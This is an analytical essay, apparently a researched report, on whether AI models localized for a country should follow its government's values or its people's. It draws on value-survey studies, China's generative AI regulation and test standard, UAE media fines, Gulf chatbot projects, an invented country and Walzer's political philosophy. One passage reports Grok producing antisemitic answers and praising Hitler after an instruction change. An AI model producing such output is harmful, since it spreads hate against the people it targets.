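# Localizing AI values: to national governments or to the peoples they govern

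## What it means to localize an AI system's values

Software companies have long localized their products for the countries where they sell them by translating the menus and changing the currency and date format. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, needs more than this, because people ask it for advice and arguments as well as facts. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage gets an answer that relies on some view of what marriage is for, and that view may be foreign to the place where the person lives. Localizing a model therefore means changing it, or the rules it runs under, to suit one country or community.

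Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but people nearly everywhere use them. Many governments want versions that fit their own countries, and some, including China, have written the values they expect into law. Adapting a model's values to a country, unlike translating a menu, requires a company to decide who speaks for that country, because the government and the people who live under it may want different answers.

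### Value export

Value export is the spread of values from a model's makers and training data to users in other societies. Researchers usually look for it by giving a model a questionnaire that social scientists have already given to thousands of people and comparing the answers. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, did this with ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones. They used a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions. The team scored how closely each model's pattern of answers matched those of individual Chinese and American respondents.

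The models, including the Chinese ones, matched the Americans better. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned American a little less, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the lean. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the model it was a Chinese national helped only slightly.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the moral questionnaire is not very reliable for this purpose, because the average Chinese profile on it resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese. Still, every model leaned by much more than that, and newer work suggests the same pattern. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, to answer as various kinds of people from those countries. None did best on its home population. The worst result of any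 model on any population was that of the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese respondents.

Most users ask chatbots for advice rather than giving them questionnaires. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including one about an arranged marriage, presented as coming from users in ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan, however, the models treated users as more collectivist than Japanese survey respondents are. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the two other AI models that scored the advice agreed only moderately, and comparing advice scores with rescaled survey averages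 gives a rough match at best.

"American" may also be only the nearest label. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in one space of ten value dimensions. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Haslett and colleagues compared their models with only two populations, so each model had to come out nearer to one or the other. Perhaps the companies' training produces a narrow, rather upbeat profile that no population holds, and this profile spreads abroad more than the outlook of ordinary Americans does.

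Critics call this cultural imperialism. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) quotes Julian Posada, a Yale professor who studies the labour behind AI data, on a modern colonialism that people often fail to recognize. The article traces the problem to training text that comes largely from North America and Europe, and to models that invent details about other cultures based on Western assumptions. Critics who make this charge add a claim about power to the survey findings, saying that the influence runs one way and that the people affected had no say in it.

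A model can absorb another country's values without anyone intending it. Chinese companies have a legal duty to uphold official socialist values, and they presumably did not set out to build models that answer like Americans. That counts against the simple story in which American firms press their values on the world. If anything, it strengthens the complaint about training data, since a country can build its own model and still import foreign values. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, raise this concern by drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought power lay partly in control over a society's dominant ideas. They ask whether a country's AI is still sovereign if its training data carry the norms of other countries.

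"Sovereign AI" is a loose term for AI that a country builds, controls or has adapted for itself. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, points out that what it should protect varies by region: personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and, for smaller economies, a supply of AI that no foreign company can switch off. These aims have little to do with values. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, recently launched an Arabic-language model that the Chinese developer MiniMax built for it.

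### Three things under one name

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a locally relevant system as one that speaks local languages, respects local laws and reflects cultural norms and values. These are separate requirements, and they raise different objections.

Language and local knowledge are the least contentious things to localize, because hardly anyone, in government or out of it, loses when a chatbot can explain a hospital form in the local language. Many popular models often fail in languages other than English, according to a 2025 Stanford paper cited in Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026). Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI sells a Cantonese model, told Gordon that schools, hospitals and the police there all work in Cantonese, and that AI that can't handle it is close to useless to them.

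But fluency in a language does not give a model local values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. Switching from English to the local language changed the models' answers, but on average, three models' answers stayed about as far from those of the language's speakers, and Qwen3-235B's moved farther away.

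Complying with local law differs from localizing values, because a company can obey a law it dislikes and tell the user that it is doing so. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes such a plan for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available there, but it would be adjusted where Emirati law prohibits content, and users would be notified when a restriction applies. In a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks the law.

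A changed value judgment comes with no such notice, so the user gets a fluent answer with a different slant and can't tell that another version exists. The specialized Emirati version of ChatGPT would apparently mix all three kinds of change. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, which relays Semafor's reporting, mentions the local dialect and content restrictions that fit Emirati law and societal values. It also cites an unnamed person involved in the project, who said that one aim was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's." Users can welcome the dialect without agreeing to the political line.

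### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can shape a model's answers when they choose the text it learns from, when they train it further to behave as an assistant, and when they run it for users. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares these stages as part of an argument about misuse, but its ratings apply equally well to localization. The "weights" in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output.

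| Stage | Who has access | Cost | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever runs the original training | Very high computing cost, high expertise | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Whoever holds the weights | Moderate to high for both | Persistent, though more training can undo it |
| Run-time controls | Whoever operates the service | Negligible to moderate computing cost, low to moderate expertise | Superficial |

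Developers filter the text they train a model on. They drop blocked websites and pages with too many words from a blocklist, or have another model grade the pages. A word list can remove a named event, but removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier and more skill. Whatever is missing from the text will be missing from the model's answers unless someone adds it in later training or in the prompt. But a developer who changes the selection has to train the model again from the start, which puts this stage beyond most governments unless they build their own model. A modest model can be affordable. Ting put the cost of training Votee's at around $250,000, against the tens of billions of dollars that the largest developers spend.

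Post-training comes after a model has learned from raw text and shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Choosing different people changes the model's values. Other methods replace the human judges with written principles, which a company can edit far more cheaply. According to eWeek, OpenAI's Emirati version would use post-training.

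Localizing a model whose weights anyone can download can take very little data and computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five kinds of people whose survey answers their models reproduced worst and trained on fewer than 1,200 examples, which took under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. In the Polish model, this cut the measured bias by 16.8 percent and improved the fit for all five groups. But the model, which had fit older Americans worst before the training, fit older Chinese people worst afterwards, and none of the worst-fit groups were the same as before. A developer who tunes a model to one population and tests it only on that population would miss this kind of shift, which could leave minorities inside the country worse served, as well as foreigners.

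Run-time controls don't change the model's weights. The operator can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, or use a separate program to screen questions and answers. It can add or remove either in moments. These controls would be enough to produce the notice about gay rights. But changing a system this quickly can be dangerous. Ball and Hackemann recount how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler after changes that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

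Naming the user's country in the prompt also does little to bring a model's answers closer to those of people who live there. Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 the user's country closed about 2 percent of the gap between its answers and that country's survey results. Asking it to predict how a person from the country would answer closed about a fifth, so the model has more information about these populations than it uses when told only the country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved under any wording. Across the models, the gains came mostly on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that prompting can change some values, but others change only when the model's weights do.

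### Whose values to aim for

A developer using any of these tools still has to choose whose values to aim for. It can defer to the state by treating the government's stated values as the country's own. It can use surveys to identify the majority's values. It can aim for the values of particular communities, such as a religious minority or an indigenous people ("a people" here means a population with values and claims of its own, distinct from the state that governs it). Or it can disregard the country and follow the individual user, who is present and can say what would help.

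Existing schemes tend to blur these options. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts values into three tiers, each constraining the one below: universal values, then national, cultural and industry values, then those of single organizations. It deliberately leaves out individual values and puts a nation and its cultures on the same tier, so it has no place for dissenters who reject the values of their government or of the majority around them. "The government" can also mean several targets. Singh and Sengupta observe that in India the central government is responsible for AI policy, while questions of language and cultural acceptability often fall to the states.

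The evidence also shows that a country is an imprecise target for localization. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers on values of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the answers matched as fifteen social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained substantially more than either alone. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people. A national version could therefore close the gap between countries but leave a poor farmer's values as far from the model's as before.

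### Three requests from one country

Marenia, an invented country, illustrates the choice between localizing to a government's values and localizing to its people's. A hereditary ruler governs it, the law forbids same-sex relationships and criticism of the ruler, and most Marenians share one religion and disapprove of homosexuality. A user there asks a chatbot how to behave at a neighbour's funeral, then asks it to make the best case for legalizing same-sex relationships, and finally asks it to write a flyer criticizing the ruler.

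The government, the majority and the dissenter all want advice about the funeral that is right for the place, including what to wear, whether to bring food and when to leave. A model that describes an American funeral fails all of them, and local knowledge would fix this. The only complication is that the neighbour may belong to a minority faith, in which case the majority's customs are wrong.

The second request involves moral and religious rules, meaning rules about conduct in areas such as sex, religion, family and alcohol. The government wants a refusal, and much of the majority may well agree. The dissenter, who could be a gay Marenian or a devout one who thinks the state should not interfere, wants the argument. But a survey showing that most Marenians disapprove of homosexuality does not establish what they want from a chatbot. Some would be content to let a neighbour read an argument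 they reject, and a preacher might want to read it to answer it.

The flyer falls under political-criticism rules, which forbid criticism of rulers, state institutions or official policy. The government again wants a refusal, but this time what the majority wants can't be inferred from its religion or customs. Marenians who agree with the ruler about homosexuality may be angry about the price of bread, and the person asking for the flyer may be a pious conservative who would have approved of refusing the second request. A developer that defers to the state refuses both requests. One that follows the majority might refuse the second but write the flyer, and one that follows the user would fulfill both.

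## What China and the Gulf states require

Marenia's ruler could copy any of several existing arrangements. China requires any chatbot offered to the public to conform to official values. The UAE fines people who publish forbidden content, whether or not a machine wrote it. In Saudi Arabia, the state's investment fund owns a company that runs a chatbot. Only China's arrangement is plainly a national value mandate, meaning a legal rule or official demand that AI output conform to values a government has stated. It is also the only one detailed enough for an engineer to test a model against.

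### The Chinese regulation

China's basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government agencies issued in 2023 and which took effect that August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

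Article 4 opens with a duty to uphold the core socialist values, which the Communist Party has promoted since 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. It doesn't explain how a chatbot should uphold a value such as friendship, or what it should do when two values, such as freedom and harmony, conflict. The article then prohibits content that other Chinese laws already ban, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, material that harms the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The remaining clauses, on discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy, would look ordinary in an American company's policy.

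Article 17 gives regulators a way to check by requiring any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A general-purpose chatbot very likely fits this description. Article 9 also makes the provider liable as the producer of whatever the model generates, much as a newspaper is liable for what it prints, even when a user asked for the text.

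A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who use the service for illegal activities, keep records and report the activity. A dissenter who asks a Chinese chatbot for a flyer against the government may therefore be reported as well as refused. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections. Article 20 lets the internet regulator call on other agencies to take "technical measures", in practice blocking, against services that foreign companies offer from outside the mainland.

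### From values to test questions

The limits on how often a model may get things wrong are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), not in the regulation itself. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the provider must prepare a minimum number of test questions and, for the first two groups, a minimum number of keywords.

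| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, obscenity | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None | 20 |
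| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Unreliable medical or financial information | None | 20 |

The first group, Appendix A.1, turns the core socialist values into a testable list of prohibited content, though it uses none of the twelve words that name those values. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and separatism and undermining social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and false information, and puts violence, obscenity and pornography in a single item. The last item is anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

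The standard thus treats a pornographic story and an essay against one-party rule as the same kind of violation. Most Chinese people probably don't want a chatbot to praise terrorism or show pornography to their children, and a government can fairly cite that to defend banning such content. It can't cite the same agreement for the political items on the list, because the public's view of them is much harder to know. The ban on harming the national image is especially broad because it doesn't require incitement, as the ban on subversion does, and could cover an accurate history of a famine.

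The first requirements concern training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means any of the first 29 risks, the provider can't use any of the source. The provider must repeat the check after collection. A foreign newspaper that often criticizes the Chinese government could fail for that reason alone, and the provider would then lose the newspaper's other articles too.

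Providers must then filter whatever remains. A manual check of at least 4,000 items of each data type must find 96 percent of them clean, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find 98 percent clean. These steps remove forbidden content but do little about the kind of value export that Haslett and colleagues measured, because an American magazine's relaxed view of divorce breaks none of the rules.

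Providers must keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and update it weekly. The standard does not supply the words, and its minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500. Each company decides how to allocate the other 7,500 and has to guess what the authorities will object to. Companies have similar discretion over the main bank of test questions, which must contain at least 2,000, because the minimums for individual risks account for only 1,130.

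To pass, a model must answer at least 1,000 questions from that bank, and at least 90 percent of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Human checkers run this test once, and software runs it again with at least as many questions. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. So it seems that a company can't pass by adding a filter to an unmodified foreign model and has to change the model itself, probably in post-training, which the standard also covers. The people who label safety data must train in the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and a reviewer must approve every item they label.

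### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

Providers must build two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions. The model must refuse the questions in the first bank, which must include at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups. It must not refuse those in the second, which cover China's system (including its political institutions), beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those from the second.

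The second bank helps users somewhat, because its 5 percent limit on refusals prevents the blanket blocking of questions about ethnicity or history that a nervous company might otherwise adopt. Under the general rule, too, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

But the limit also stops a model from staying out of politics. If a user asks how the National People's Congress works, the model must answer, and a polite refusal counts as a failure. The answer must not harm the national image or undermine social stability, so the easiest way to pass is to train the model to give the official account. Under the standard, measures to improve accuracy should also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which disadvantages people whose views fall outside it.

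The company decides which bank each question belongs in, and many questions could go in either. "Why does China not hold competitive national elections?" is a question about the country's system, but a frank answer might count as an attack on it. Companies seem to be cautious about people whose names the state has tried to erase. None of the three chatbots in Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. A company that makes a specialized model can leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank, but it must then put them in the first, so a medical chatbot would have to refuse all questions about politics.

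The standard protects members of ethnic minorities from insult but doesn't let the group make political claims against the state. It treats discrimination by ethnicity or belief as a separate risk, with keywords and test questions, which should protect a Tibetan user from a model that repeats slurs. However, an argument for Tibetan independence falls under separatism.

### Who wrote the standard and who enforces it

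The standard lists 41 drafting organizations. They include the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, and many of the companies that have to comply, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The companies' involvement may explain why the requirements are easy to turn into an engineering checklist. No organization on the list represents users, religious communities or ethnic minorities. The standard is good evidence of what the state wants and what the industry can deliver, but hardly any evidence of what Chinese people want from a chatbot.

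Compliance is officially voluntary, because "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. But the standard exists to support the filing process, and regulators and outside testers use it, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has strong reason to follow it. In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. This doubt seems most reasonable for the rules on copyright and personal data, because checking them requires access to a company's records, whereas an official can check the political rules by asking the chatbot a question.

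After launch, providers must have monitoring staff who keep up with national policy, and they must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. The rules also cover models that run on a phone or other device. For phones that come with an official AI service, the Chinese standard requires a built-in module that screens output by keyword and keeps safety logs. The standard can't do much about a model that someone downloads and runs privately. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, has argued that small models on smartphones will be hard for governments to control.

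### Companion chatbots

Chinese regulators have since issued rules that apply the core socialist values to chatbots that imitate a human personality, such as AI girlfriends and companions for the elderly. The internet regulator and four other authorities adopted the rules on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. They took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

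China's rules for AI companion services ban more types of content than its rules for general chatbots. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, Article 8 of the final text forbids violations of the core socialist values, subversion, illegal religious activities, incitement of "group confrontation" and "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that cast doubt on the Communist Party's version. The firm adds that providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones.

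Unlike the general standard, which mostly specifies what companies must leave out, the draft of December 2025 specified what they must put in. Training data had to comply with socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture", as heise online's *China* reported. The same draft banned emotional manipulation, called for a reminder to take a break after two hours and required a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. Many people in any country would welcome these protections. As in Appendix A.1, popular safeguards were combined with political controls. The controls may matter more here, because people tell an AI companion things that they would never post in public.

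### Fines for publishers in the UAE

The Emirati rules come from a media law that took effect in December 2023, before most official concern with chatbots. Al Tamimi & Company's *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE* (2025) explains that the law's content standards apply to all media activity, from broadcasting to social media. Accounts differ on how many standards there are. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025), which sets the penalties, lists 20 violations of the standards, each with four levels of fine according to severity. The table shows the lowest and highest fines for six of these violations. One UAE dirham is worth about 27 US cents.

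| Violation | Lowest fine (dirhams) | Highest fine (dirhams) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespecting God, Islamic beliefs or other religions and beliefs | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disrespecting the system of governance, its symbols or institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting the state's domestic and foreign policies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Violating public decency, demeaning women or promoting "destructive ideologies" | 25,000 | 100,000 |
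| Undermining society's prevailing values or neglecting the public interest | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreading rumours or misleading information | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The UAE's rules cover both political criticism and moral and religious offences, and the fines suggest the government's priorities. Insulting religion carries the highest fine. But the fine for disrespecting government policy can be five times the fine for undermining the prevailing values of society, the rule that comes closest to protecting what people themselves believe. It is unclear whose values count under that rule, since most UAE residents are foreign nationals.

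In the UAE, a committee of three to seven media specialists decides each case, weighing the political impact of the content among other things. The authorities can double a fine for a repeat violation within a year. According to Gulf News' *Up to Dh1 million penalties for violating UAE new media law*, they can also close a business permanently or for up to six months, or revoke its licence. Anyone who objects must complain to the authority that handles the penalties, and if the authority doesn't reply within 15 days, the complaint fails.

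The resolution does not mention AI, but the UAE Media Council, which regulates the sector, linked the two in a September 2025 statement. The state news agency carried the statement, which also appears in Aletihad's *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content* (2025). The council said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval is a violation. As worded, this covers flattering images as well as mocking ones. The council also warned against using AI to spread misinformation, defame people or attack society's values. It addressed the warning to social media users, media institutions and content creators, and did not mention the companies that build the models.

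China and the UAE differ mainly in who is liable for a forbidden answer. Chinese law treats the provider as the author, so the answer is a violation as soon as it appears on the user's screen. The UAE's fines apply to people and organizations engaged in media activities, so someone who reads a forbidden argument in a private chat has apparently published nothing, and whoever posts it takes the risk. The Emirati rules also contain no pass mark, question bank or keyword count for a model to satisfy.

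The Gulf's content rules extend to "digital platforms", according to Randeniya, Bandara and colleagues, lawyers who advise on the rules, and an official could argue that a chatbot is one. A developer might also restrict its model without any legal duty, to spare its customers a fine or to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products. In this way, the rules encourage deference to the state without requiring it.

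### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

Semafor reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. That version would go beyond anything these media rules require. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A G42-backed investment vehicle bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

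The story is less alarming than its most quoted line suggests. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the Emirati government's own use, and it is not unusual for a government to want its civil servants' software to reflect its policies. The unnamed source's remark about the monarchy's political line described what the UAE hoped for, not a specification, and the details were still under discussion at the time. OpenAI has since published its own rules on what localization may change.

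The partnership has since grown, but as of early December 2026 there seem to be no reports that the Emirati version has launched. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes agreements announced at the start of November and doesn't mention that version. One agreement covers converting selected regulations into a form that software can read, so that AI can help officials with routine checks on permits and certificates. So far this work consists of a single pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

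Another agreement could matter more for values. Under it, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 company, will promote OpenAI's technology across government, business and education in the UAE for five years. The tuned version may have become part of this work, it may be in use unannounced, or the parties may have dropped it. If it reaches schools, the reassurance that it is only for civil servants will no longer apply.

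### Saudi Arabia's state-owned chatbot

The Saudi state can influence Humain Chat because the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the company behind the chatbot. Humain Chat runs on ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that began at a national AI centre under the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency that also regulates technology. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* traces the project to a pilot in 2023. Humain then took it over and launched the app in August 2025.

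In its launch announcement, HUMAIN (2025) described the model as fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage. The company trained it on a very large collection of Arabic text, then refined it with input from more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. This is more consultation than most developers report, but HUMAIN doesn't say in the announcement who these people were, how it chose them or what happened when they disagreed. Muslims disagree about a good deal, even within Saudi Arabia, where the Shia minority's religious practice differs from that of the Sunni majority. HUMAIN also wants to serve 2 billion Muslims worldwide, most of whom are not Arabs. If it succeeds, Saudi choices about what counts as Islamic will spread to Indonesia and Nigeria, making Saudi Arabia a new exporter of values through AI.

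Outsiders have checked the model's abilities more than its values. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, verified that it was the best Arabic model from the Arab world on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, tested the model's app from Riyadh with 23 prompts, each run five times. Three American AI models graded the answers out of five, giving 4.92 for writing tasks, 4.74 for formal Arabic and 4.54 for safety.

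The app was weaker in dialects. When asked in the dialect of central Arabia about the weather, it often replied with a forecast in English. The paper's dialect scores are also hard to reconcile, because it reports an overall average of 4.21 but no single dialect scored above about 3.8.

None of Nacar's seven categories covers politics. The paper mentions that the model responds appropriately to "sensitive history queries" but includes neither the questions nor the answers, and a critic might object to an answer that a Saudi official finds appropriate. Gizmodo relays a concern from Bloomberg that Humain Chat might comply with government censorship requests, because a state agency started the project. The concern is reasonable for a state-owned product, but there seems to be no published test of how the app handles political questions.

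Humain is adding partners from both the United States and China. In September 2026 it unveiled humain-m3, a model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). MiniMax trained the model on more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of original Arabic text, according to Sada El-Balad's *هيوماين السعودية تطلق نموذج الذكاء الاصطناعي humain-m3 المتخصص في اللغة العربية*. Humain planned to publish the weights after safety and alignment tests.

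MiniMax is also one of the 41 organizations that drafted the Chinese standard, and it based humain-m3 on its own M3 series. Humain-m3, though meant for Saudi users, could therefore retain some behaviors that MiniMax trained into its models for Chinese regulators, such as reluctance to discuss Tiananmen Square. Whether it does is not yet known, but this will be easy to test once the weights are public. In the other direction, HUMAIN (2026) announced plans in August to offer ALLaM through Microsoft's AI products, which would put a Saudi state company's model in American office software.

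### Marenia's three requests under each set of rules

Suppose that Marenia adopted each country's rules in turn. The user who asks how to behave at a neighbour's funeral would get help under all of them. The Chinese standard forbids a model to refuse questions about customs or beliefs. Nothing in the Emirati rules discourages an answer, and Humain built its chatbot to give this kind of advice. But if the neighbour belonged to a faith that the state had banned, a companion chatbot under China's 2026 measures might treat the funeral as an illegal religious activity and decline to discuss it.

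The response to the request for the best case for legalizing same-sex relationships is harder to predict. None of the 31 Chinese risks mentions homosexuality, and same-sex relationships are legal in China. The list of forms of discrimination also omits sexual orientation, although it has a catch-all for other types. In Marenia, where the law forbids these relationships, a censor could try to cite the last item in Appendix A.1, which covers anything else the law prohibits. Arguing for a change to the law does not break it, but a cautious company would probably add the topic to its keyword library anyway.

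Under the Emirati rules, the chatbot could apparently write the argument for a private reader. A user who posted it could face a fine of up to 100,000 dirhams for offending public decency or undermining society's values, and more if the authorities decided it insulted Islam. Humain Chat would probably decline or answer according to Islamic law, but this is a guess based on its marketing.

The flyer against the ruler is the most restricted request. A Chinese-style standard would class it as one to refuse, as subversion or harm to the national image, and a user who kept trying could lose access to the service. In the UAE, a user who handed out the flyer could be fined 500,000 dirhams for disrespecting the system of governance and another 20,000 for printing it without a permit. Including an AI-generated picture of the ruler would be a further violation unless the ruler's officials had approved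 it. Humain Chat belongs to a fund that the Saudi crown prince chairs, and it would probably refuse to write the flyer.

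## The case for deferring to governments

A developer that refuses to write the flyer against Marenia's ruler may only be avoiding a fine. But there is also a principled case for deference to the state. Political philosophers worked out most of it decades ago, in arguments about war and foreign policy. It has four steps:

1. Outsiders should not choose a people's values for it.
2. A people settles such matters through its state.
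3. Outsiders should therefore take the values that the state announces as the people's own.
4. A developer that adapts a model to the country should therefore build it to those values.

Anyone who objects to exporting values already accepts something like the first step. It is harder to show that a government can stand in for its people, and harder still to show that a duty to leave a country alone implies a duty to build what its rulers order.

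### Why outsiders should not choose

The United Nations adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), one of its two main human rights treaties, in 1966. Under Article 1, all peoples have the right of self-determination, which includes freely pursuing their "economic, social and cultural development". *General Comment 12* (1984), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, calls this right an essential condition for protecting individual rights. It adds that states must not interfere in one another's internal affairs in ways that harm the exercise of self-determination.

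A people's cultural development plausibly includes what it teaches children about marriage, faith and duty to parents. If Marenian teenagers ask a chatbot built in California about these subjects, an American company gains influence over that teaching without any Marenian's consent. The treaty places its duties on states, but the moral idea behind it extends easily to companies.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, tested this idea on an invented case. A revolution in Algeria that promised democracy has ended in a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's history and culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water, would turn everyone there into a Swedish-style social democrat. Algerians would gain civil liberties and equality for women, and would not feel they had lost anything. Walzer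 assumes that Swedish politics are far better but is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical. He argues that Algerians value their own religion and politics, even though no individual Algerian chose them from a range of alternatives, and that foreigners' preferences can't override that.

Few arguments against value export are stronger. A chatbot is much weaker than the chemical because people choose to use it, can argue with it and remember what they believed before. But they can't easily notice a slant in its advice, such as the individualism that Jeripity Venkata measured, and the same slant reaches millions of them.

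However, the example doesn't support any particular replacement. Suppose Algeria's generals adjusted the chemical so that everyone adored them. Walzer doesn't discuss this case, but the objection would be much the same. He wants to protect the process by which Algerians argue, compromise and change their country, and the generals would end it as surely as the Swedes would. A chatbot that a government has quietly tuned to praise it interferes with the same process, though to a lesser degree.

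Walzer has a more practical reason for keeping political communities separate. If the whole world were a single political arena and it turned brutal, people would have nowhere to flee and no example of a different way to live. A handful of models that gave the same moral advice everywhere would pose a milder form of this risk. That is a reason to want variety among models, but one official version per country would provide only some of that variety.

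### Presuming that a government fits its people

A defender of deference can use the main argument of Walzer's essay to move from respecting a people to deferring to its state. The essay defends his 1977 book, *Just and Unjust Wars*, against four critics who thought it protected tyrants. Walzer argues that foreigners always deal with a state, which is a union of government and people, and never with a government alone. They know too little about its history, loyalties and resentments to judge how well the two belong together. He argues that they should presume a "fit" between them out of respect for the community.

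A government can therefore be illegitimate at home and still have a claim against foreign intervention. The citizens of a dictatorship are free to rebel, because by democratic standards it does not represent them. Foreigners have to accept a much wider range of governments, since an authoritarian regime may reflect a way of life that its people share. Walzer does not think ordinary oppression justifies intervention. He allows intervention only when a national community inside the state is in active revolt, when another foreign power has already joined a civil war, or when the government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people.

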